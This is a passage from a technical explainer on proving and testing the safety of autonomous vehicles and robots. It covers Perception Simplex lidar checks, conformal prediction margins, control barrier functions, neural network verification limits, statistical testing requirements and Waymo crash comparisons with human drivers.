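Protective fields are hard to adapt to cars because a car at 30 mph needs about 22 m to stop, and a fixed field of that length would trigger on parked cars at every bend. The simplex architecture keeps an independent check but makes it more selective. Complex software does the normal driving, and a much simpler program, which engineers can analyse completely, overrides it when necessary.

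Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply this to missed obstacles. Their "mission layer" is Apollo 5.0, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The "safety layer" finds obstacles with a geometric lidar algorithm that involves no learning. Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer does the following:

1. It takes each obstacle that its own algorithm has found and checks whether the mission layer's detections cover it.
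2. If they don't, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop, given the obstacle's speed and how hard it could accelerate.
3. If they could, it brakes.

The comparison ignores what the obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a planner can avoid collisions if it knows which areas are occupied, without separating them into objects or classes. The comparison also accepts a detection that places an obstacle too close, but not one that places it much too far away.

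The safety layer's override ends as soon as the mission layer detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of hitting a deer, which may be better than swerving into another vehicle. The safety layer is too simple to judge which is better.

This design would probably not have prevented the Uber crash, although Bansal and colleagues include it among the fatal crashes that motivate their work. Uber's software had detected Elaine Herzberg but misclassified her and predicted her path incorrectly. A check only for missing obstacles would not have intervened, because she was already on the software's list of detected obstacles.

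### When the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, has to separate obstacles from the road. It works upwards through the lidar's beams in each direction, from the lowest, and calculates the slope of the line between each return and the one below it:

slope = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance)

On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair of returns to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point, and everything above it, as an obstacle.

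Suppose the lidar is 2.18 m above the road and its beams are 0.3° apart. One beam reaches the road 29 m ahead, and the next hits a box 30 m ahead, 8 cm above the ground. The slope between the two returns is about 5°, so the algorithm treats the second return as road. If the box is 20 cm tall, no other beam hits it and the algorithm does not detect it. If the box is 25 cm tall, another beam hits it at a height of 24 cm. The slope between the two returns on the box is 90°, so the algorithm detects it.

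*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by the same team, proves the general rule. The algorithm always detects an upright obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the slope from the last road return exceeds the threshold. For any lidar, these conditions give the smallest obstacle height that is certain to be detected at each distance. With the lidar settings of Waymo's public dataset, that height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m.

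The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- **Returns:** Every beam must return from the first solid thing it meets. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces.
- **Width:** The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. With the Waymo settings, that is just under 18 cm at 75 m.
- **Road in front:** At least one beam must reach the road before the obstacle. The lowest beam of Waymo's roof lidar meets the road 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover everything closer.

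The proof also covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. The full algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and a mistake there could still remove a real obstacle.

Fog shortens the lidar's range and weakens the safety guarantee that depends on it. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, or 10 m and 1 m for the 100 m lidar in their simulations. The lowest beam meets the road 3.9 m away, so in dense fog the lidar would get no return from the road and the guarantee would lapse completely. A car with this system has to recognise fog and slow down or stop.

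### Tests of the lidar check

The team first ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contain 98,224 labelled appearances of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the method and posed a risk of collision. The algorithm passed the automatic check on 7,402 of them.

The researchers then examined the other 163 cases by hand. In 153, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or offset from it. In the other ten, all involving one vehicle, the algorithm had found the vehicle but split it into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing.

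This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes would be, because the same objects appear in many consecutive frames. If each object appears in 50 frames on average, the test contains only about 150 different objects. Zero misses among 150 objects is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2%. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves, and none of the scenes had bad weather.

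Bansal and colleagues used the stopping-distance formula to calculate a safe speed of 17.7 m/s (40 mph) for the complete system. They assumed a stationary obstacle 0.75 m high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 m, which implies that the simulated lidar was certain to detect the obstacle only within that distance, despite its range of 100 m. More closely spaced beams would raise the safe speed.

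The assumed delay looks too short. The safety layer's calculations took up to 48 milliseconds in the team's measurements, and a real car also has to wait for the next scan and build up brake pressure. With a total delay of half a second, the safe speed falls to 14.4 m/s, or 32 mph.

They ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately, which is the best that braking can achieve. Even immediate braking could not prevent a collision in the runs that began at 15 m/s and 10 m away. Above the limit, the system collided more often than a car that braked immediately.

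False detections by the lidar algorithm caused some extra braking when the mission layer was working properly. In the paper's one example, this had little effect on the car's speed. A developer would need to know how often such braking happens per kilometre on real roads.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it holds only if no data are delayed or lost. A developer can check each of these conditions against the operating domain, which is much harder to do for a neural network. However, the simulations cannot replace tests on a real car. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the same detection rule to air taxis.

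### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a camera-based detector and a lidar check each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, the shared misses alone occur once in 10,000:

both miss = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
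|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Once the common share reaches 10%, reducing independent misses hardly helps. Eliminating all of them in both channels would improve the combined miss rate only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000. The developer would do better to find the shared causes, such as thick fog or a clean glass door.

Shared causes of failure can also lie outside the sensors. IFA gives the example of two controllers on one power supply, where a single overvoltage can disable both, even if their designs differ. For two-channel systems, ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, and a design must score at least 65 points, according to Keyence's *PL Parameters*. The score reflects good engineering practice but does not measure how often a particular camera and lidar miss the same person.

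### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on cameras, while Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with lidar and radar. In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar reduce safety, because when their readings conflict with those from the cameras, it is unclear which to trust. He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

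Some evidence supports this concern. Bansal and colleagues partly blame several fatal crashes on designs that mix safety with other goals when combining sensor data. Song and colleagues also report tests in which poor timing between camera and lidar harmed a combined detector more than bad weather did.

The usual reply is that a disagreement between the two systems is useful information, and that developers can decide in advance how the car should respond. In Perception Simplex, for example, the car brakes if lidar finds an obstacle that the main software has missed and whose path could cross the car's.

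Any such rule trades missed obstacles against false stops. Suppose each of two sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000 and causes one false stop every 1,000 km, all independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, misses fall to one in a million but false stops double to one every 500 km. If it brakes only when both agree, false stops almost disappear but misses double to one in 500. For emergency braking, a workable answer to Musk's question is therefore to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, provided that false stops are rare enough to be acceptable.

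Removing radar has not clearly solved the problem of false stops either. NHTSA opened its 2022 inquiry into sudden braking after complaints about 2021 and 2022 Teslas, many of them built without radar.

In a camera-only design, more conditions can also impair every sensor at once. Extra cameras help if one lens is dirty, but darkness and fog affect all of them. In the simulated snow described earlier, a camera-only detector lost most of its score, while one that also used lidar lost very little. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence without a comparison with other cars.

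This evidence favors adding a second kind of sensor, at least for cars that drive without a human ready to take over. It does not prove that cameras alone can never be safe enough, especially at low speed and in good weather. A camera-only car could run a geometric check by comparing the views from two cameras. However, Bansal and colleagues note that the distance error of such a pair grows with the square of the distance, while lidar's grows in proportion to it. If both methods are off by 10 cm at 10 m, the camera pair is off by 1.6 m at 40 m and the lidar by 0.4 m.

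## What can be proved about navigation that relies on a learned detector?

The lidar check in Perception Simplex has a proof because simple geometry determines when it detects an obstacle. Nobody has a comparable proof for a neural network that recognises people in images. Researchers instead prove conditional statements, for example that the robot will not hit anything if the network's errors stay within a stated limit.

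Most of these limits concern the error in a reported object's position. A proof that allows for a bounding box 20 cm out of place does not cover a person the detector misses entirely.

### Enlarging the box

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) calls a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. Intersection over union (IoU) does not measure this, because a slightly small box can have a high IoU and still leave an arm outside. A box that is much too large has a low IoU but still keeps the car away from the person.

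One remedy is to enlarge every box after detection. In one example, the worst boxes in the training images had to be made 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall to cover the labels, so the software enlarges every box by those factors at run time.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The argument first rested on two premises: the factors work on all training images, and the training images represent the operating domain. The proof also needed a third premise, that the hand-drawn labels surround the people. The second premise is extremely strong, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires anything true of the detector on every training image to hold on every image the detector will ever receive.

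Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, avoid that premise by working out the worst case. Their theorem states that if the IoU between the predicted and true boxes is at least α, enlarging the predicted box around its centre by the factor

k = (2 − α) / α

always covers the true box, and that no smaller factor works in every case.

Suppose the true box is 60 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the same height but covers only the left 30 pixels, so the IoU is 0.5. The centre of the predicted box is 15 pixels from its own left edge and 45 pixels from the right edge of the true box. To cover the true box, the predicted box's half-width has to grow from 15 to 45 pixels, which is the factor of 3 that the formula gives.

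No arrangement is worse than the one in the example. The overlap covers at least a fraction α of the true box's area, so its width and height are each at least α times those of the true box. The gap on one side is largest when the overlap touches the opposite edge, as it does there. The predicted box contains the overlap, so enlarging the predicted box covers at least as much as enlarging the overlap.

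Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with the widening that a small detector's boxes for cars actually needed on simulated street images.

| IoU at least | Factor that always works | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Tripling every box is expensive. A parked car 1.8 m wide would take up 5.4 m of road, probably including the next lane.

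The planner's safety margin can partly compensate for the detector's localization error. The uncovered strip is at most (1 − α) times the object's true width, so at an IoU of 0.5 a margin of 25 cm is enough for a person 50 cm wide. The margin helps less with large objects. Schuster and colleagues calculate that for the largest car allowed in Germany, seen diagonally, a margin of 50 cm reduces the factor only from 3 to 2.87.

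A robot cannot check the theorem's condition while driving, because computing IoU requires the true box. The theorem covers the detections that a benchmark would count as correct at that IoU. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. Their boxes are flat regions of the image, so enlarging them does not correct an error in distance.

### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction chooses a margin from measured errors, without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution. The developer collects N errors on data that the network did not train on, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

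k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is now the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95, so the developer takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 32 cm, the robot widens every obstacle by 32 cm on each side. The theorem is

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest past error) ≥ 1 − α

This follows from ranking the new error together with the 99 old ones. If every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

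That condition on the orderings is called exchangeability. Errors drawn independently under the same conditions satisfy it. It fails when ninety-nine errors come from consecutive frames of one person and the next comes from a frame of someone else, or when the errors were recorded by day and the robot drives at night.

Guaranteeing a small failure rate takes a lot of data. A target of one failure in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 measured errors, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The stated rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 measured errors, the true success rate for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

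A margin that holds for one frame may fail in the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a single error for each journey. For a pedestrian, this error is the largest distance between their predicted and actual positions at any moment, so the 95% applies to the whole path.

### When the robot's actions change the errors

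Pedestrians may cross in front of a slow car but wait for one that is accelerating. Errors recorded with the slow car are then not exchangeable with errors recorded with the faster one. Recalibrating does not solve this, because the new margin changes how the car drives, and pedestrians change their behaviour again in response.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how much can change at each update. They assume that a pedestrian's path shifts by at most β times the change in the car's commands, and add that amount to the margin:

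new margin = calibrated margin + β × (largest change in any command)

If β is 0.5 m per m/s² and the new plan changes the acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s², the margin grows by 20 cm. The method was demonstrated on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. In real traffic, β is the weak point, because a slightly slower car can lead a person to cross instead of waiting. That moves their path by metres, and a β large enough to cover that change might be too large to be useful.

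The same problem arises with obstacles that never move. If a robot widens its boxes, it takes a different route and sees the obstacles from angles that the calibration data may not include. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, deal with this by computing one error for a whole room:

1. Collect sample rooms, for example 400, in which the true position of every obstacle is known.
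2. In each room, find the smallest widening that makes the boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled robot position.
3. Apply conformal prediction to these numbers, one per room.

Each number reflects the worst position, so the guarantee does not depend on the robot's route. The theorem is that in a new room of the same kind, the chance that the widened boxes fail to cover an obstacle from at least one of those positions is at most ε. If the planner is safe whenever its map is correct, the chance of a collision is also at most ε. Both bounds hold with 99% confidence over the choice of sample rooms.

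By this definition, a chair that the detector misses also counts as an error. Neighbouring boxes would have to grow until they covered it, and if there are no boxes at all, no amount of widening is enough. The guarantee therefore includes missed objects, provided that misses are as common in the sample rooms as in new ones.

For a target of 85% safe rooms, the widening was 0.73 m on each side, so a chair 0.5 m wide takes up almost 2 m. The robot recovers some of this space as it moves, because it treats a spot as free once any view shows that it is free. This is sound because the guarantee covers all the views at once.

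Dixit and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, and it stayed safe in 90% of them. A version that averaged the errors over positions widened the detector's bounding boxes by only 2 cm. That version mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

Thirty runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 74% to 98%. The sample rooms were also simulated, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the real room. The chairs did not move during the runs. Even if the guarantee held exactly, a robot that entered 20 new rooms a day could fail in three of them.

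### Keeping the robot in a safe set

A correct map prevents a collision only if the robot brakes in time. A control barrier function turns this requirement into a condition on every command. The developer defines a function h of the state x, which includes the robot's position relative to obstacles. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The controller may use only commands for which

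rate of change of h ≥ −c · h(x)

where c is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h.) Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, restate the basic theorem: a robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it. The theorem assumes that the controller knows the exact state and that its commands vary smoothly enough with it.

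For the delivery robot, let h be the distance to a standing person minus 0.5 m, and let c be 1 per second. When the robot drives straight at the person, h falls at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ h. The robot may drive at 1.5 m/s when the person is 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 1 m away, and it has to stop at 0.5 m. Following this limit takes at most 1.5 m/s² of braking, which is the most the robot's brakes can provide.

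A safety filter can apply this condition to any planner by replacing each command that violates it with the nearest command that satisfies it. Software works in steps, so Zheng and colleagues also give a version in which h must keep at least a fixed share of its value from one step to the next. With a share of 0.9 and ten steps a second, the delivery robot has the same speed limits.

If the perception system places the person 30 cm too far away, the robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s when the true distance is 0.5 m. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates such errors, which make the robot appear safer than it is. An ordinary filter let the system leave the safe set, while a more robust one kept it inside.

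Dean and colleagues' version assumes that the estimated state x̂ differs from the true state by at most ε. It requires

rate of change of h at x̂ − ε · (A + B · |u|) ≥ −c · h(x̂)

where u is the command, and A and B measure how quickly the terms of the condition can change as the state changes. In the head-on example, A is 1 and B is 0, so the speed limit becomes v ≤ h(x̂) − ε. With ε = 0.3 m, the robot stops at an estimated distance of 0.8 m, which means a true distance of at least 0.5 m.

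Dean and colleagues prove that a robot obeying this condition stays in the true safe set. If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. In that case, they let the controller relax it slightly, which gives up the strict guarantee.

In a simulated test of the method, a Segway, which is a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, used a model trained on 800 labelled images to estimate its position and tilt from a camera. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which assumed an error limit of ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover even this simulation. An error limit estimated from data can always turn out to be slightly too small, or much too small in unfamiliar conditions.

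*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) applies the approach to a Segway that must not cross a line, and reports that the experiments confirmed the guarantees. The hardware test in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) was less encouraging. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, with an error limit that changed over time. A filter with fixed settings made it brake early and stray further from its path. A less cautious version became unsafe because its settings did not adapt when the position estimate grew less certain.

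### Regions that should contain the obstacle

A perception contract can replace the single error limit with a region on the map. Given the robot's state x and the perception system's output ŷ, it specifies a set A(x, ŷ) that should contain the true obstacle with high probability. Earlier contracts of this type used one ellipse, which for an L-shaped sofa either covers a lot of empty floor or leaves part of the sofa outside.

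Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, train a network to output several ellipses, up to seven in scenes with more than one object. Each ellipse comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and contains the points y for which

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ 5.99

On a flat map, this region is an ellipse that holds 95% of the distribution. If the standard deviation is 20 cm in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 49 cm. Training rewards the network when its ellipses cover real obstacle points and penalises it when they cover free floor. A barrier function for each ellipse then keeps the robot outside it.

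The guarantee concerns the network's average loss, a score for how poorly the ellipses cover the obstacles. For M independent trials that played no part in training, with confidence 1 − δ,

true average loss ≤ measured average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2M))

At 95% confidence, the term added to the bound to account for the limited number of trials is 0.17 for 50 trials, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000. If the same trials were also used for training, the bound needs a further term that grows with the network's flexibility. The loss is a smoothed score and can be small for a point just outside the ellipses, so it is not strictly an upper limit on the share of uncovered points, although Du and colleagues treat it as one.

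The method was compared with one-ellipse and two-ellipse contracts in 50 simulated runs per scene. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 500 steps without a collision.

| Scene | One ellipse | Two ellipses | Several ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa and chair | 76% | 70% | 88% |
| Several sofas | 74% | 86% | 90% |

The new method performed best in both scenes, but 10% to 12% of its runs failed, even though its ellipses covered more than 99% of obstacle points on average in separate tests. Some of the failures may just have been slow runs. In the scene with the sofa and chair, coverage fell below 95% in 1.7% of steps, or about seven steps in a typical run.

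### A probability for the whole journey

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the risk from hazards that the robot has not detected. Its framework, CORE, uses a vision-language model to infer safety rules from camera images, whereas Feng and colleagues' system needs a person to state them. A rule might be, for example, that the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe or that a row of cones closes the space between them. Like that system, CORE finds these objects with an open-vocabulary network and maps them with depth data. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of the unsafe areas.

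Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not detected, and define

D = c / (r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D rises as the robot approaches the region and reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot enters it. The theorem states that if the robot makes enough observations to keep the expected value of D at or below

(δ − γ) · c/ℓ

then the probability that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ. Here γ is the share of situations in which the assumed detection rate is wrong.

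The proof uses Ville's inequality. In gambling, the inequality means that someone who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten coins. The same reasoning applies to D as long as it does not rise on average from one observation to the next. If D starts at a fraction δ − γ of its maximum, the chance that it ever reaches the maximum is at most δ − γ. Adding γ for the situations that the model does not cover gives a total bound of δ.

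In a test on 100 images, the vision-language model correctly identified 85% of the unsafe regions. Ravichandran and colleagues assumed 75% in their calculation to allow for sampling error. At 0.35 m/s, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover 4 m, which is enough time for three answers from the model if each takes about three seconds. If the answers are independent, the chance that the model misses a hazard all three times is 0.25³, or 1.6%. The full calculation, which also counts near approaches, gives a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys are safe.

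The model's measured response time was 4.1 to 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two answers. The chance of missing the hazard both times is 6.3%, still below 10%. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s would cover the 4 m before the first answer arrived.

It is much more doubtful that the model's answers are independent. The paper's main text reserves a third of the allowed risk for situations in which the detection rate is wrong, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ, the term for those situations, to zero. The appendix calls this assumption "not conservative". If the model never recognises a quarter of hazards, even after repeated attempts, the guarantee drops to 75% of journeys. BEVFusion failed to detect the vehicle ahead for 19 seconds, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

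The experiments included tasks in which the planner deliberately steered the robot towards a hazard, and harmless tasks in which the filter did not need to intervene.

| Setting and method | Hazard avoided | Harmless task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Simulation, rules written in advance | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Simulation, physical obstacles only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
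| Real robot, CORE | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Real robot, physical obstacles only | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The simulated result of 93% is consistent with the 90% guarantee, but 15 real runs are too few to test it. On the real robot, most of CORE's failures came from missing an object in the image or misplacing it on the map. The 100-image test measured only the vision-language model's answers, so the guarantee does not account for errors in these later steps. None of CORE's failures came from the barrier function.

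### Verifying the network itself

Proving that the network never misses a person would be more direct. Verification tools can prove limited statements about a network, for example that no change of up to 1% in any pixel of a given image makes a particular detection disappear.

Exact proofs are difficult because of the number of cases. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the allowed pixel changes could make a unit's input either positive or negative, an exact proof may have to consider both cases. Thirty such units give up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, and a detector can have millions of units. Good tools rule out many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

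Faster tools instead calculate a range for each unit that contains every value the unit can take but can be far too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The excess width builds up over many layers until the tool can no longer rule out a miss, even if none is possible.

Proving that a detector finds everyone would require a formula that picks out exactly those images that contain a person, among all possible arrangements of 2.8 million colour values in a 1280 × 720 image. Nobody has such a formula, which is why developers train a network on examples. More computing power would not provide one.

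A proof about small pixel changes avoids the problem by starting from an image that someone has already labelled. But when the person in the image turns sideways, many pixels change by far more than 1%, and the proof no longer applies. Dixit and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier verification work does not guarantee that a network will perform well in new environments.

### Driving rules that take perception as given

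Formal rules for planning have the opposite limitation. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines the distances that a car must keep and how it must respond when they become too short. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d = v·t + a·t²/2 + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the following car's speed, w is the leading car's speed and t is the response time. The following car might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the leading car brakes at B at most. If everyone obeys the full set of rules, the model rules out collisions.

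At 60 mph, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 33 m. If the leading car is 2 m/s slower than the perception system reports, the gap should be 6 m longer. If the perception system does not report the leading car at all, the rule sets no minimum gap, so the planner can follow the rule and still hit the car.

Like RSS, safe planning methods typically assume perfect knowledge of the robot's state and surroundings, as Dixit and colleagues observe.

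### Obstacles that the detector never reports

If the planner is safe whenever its map is correct, the chance of a collision in an encounter is at most the sum of two probabilities:

P(collision) ≤ P(obstacle not reported in time) + P(position error larger than the margin)

If a detector fails to report 1% of people in time, and the position error exceeds the margin for 0.1% of the rest, the limit on risk is about 1.1%. A better margin that cuts the 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the limit only to about 1.01%. A proof about box enlargement or a bounded error in a barrier function therefore addresses less than a tenth of this robot's risk.

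The room-by-room method and CORE account for missed objects, but they estimate how often misses occur from sample data. The verifiable lidar check does not need this estimate because it relies on physical conditions. When those conditions hold, the check can protect against obstacles the detector fails to report, while a proven margin protects against those it reports in the wrong place.

Relying on sample data alone also limits how small a risk a developer can prove. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million rooms, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 sample rooms, each with every obstacle measured.

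## How much testing does a claim of safety need?

To show that a failure is rare, a developer has to observe the robot in many situations where the failure could have happened. A short calculation shows how many situations are needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

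(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This result is called the rule of three. A warehouse robot that meets ten people an hour would need 3,000 encounters without a miss, which takes 300 hours, to show that its detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Someone also has to check the recordings, because the robot's log contains only the people it detected.

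Performance Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 60 years for ten robots that each run 5,000 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about seven months, but the robots would be working among people during that time without evidence that they met the limit.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the death rate with human drivers had risen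 to 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, which lowers the requirement to 224 million miles.

A safe car can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate of 2013, it has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles.

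### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
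| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and that the human figure is exact.

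Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Over 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but Waymo (2025) called this early evidence because the number of events was small.

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's own mileage. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

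Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it multiplies the human injury crash rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless and test cars from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, over 50 million miles, with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas. A ratio below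 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Struck from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall reduction of 68% is strong evidence, particularly because IIHS did not use Waymo's benchmark. For pedestrians and cyclists, the intervals are so wide that the cars could have been much safer or considerably less safe than human drivers. Waymo's larger dataset shows clear reductions for both groups, but no independent reviewer read the written accounts for it.

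The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in some cities. In Phoenix, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS counts 1.33. The correction for unreported crashes fully explains this difference. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27, and the correction explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets where its cars drive most. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although this result is based on only five crashes.

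Teoh and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Judging a crash from a short account is subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as an attentive person. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The president of IIHS said the cars are safer "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

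Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported crashes because they don't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in the study.

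These results all concern Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, because US law does not require operators to report mileage and the others publish little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files crash reports by comparing the mix of crash types, but the mix cannot show whether a company's cars crash often.

### Do the data settle deaths?

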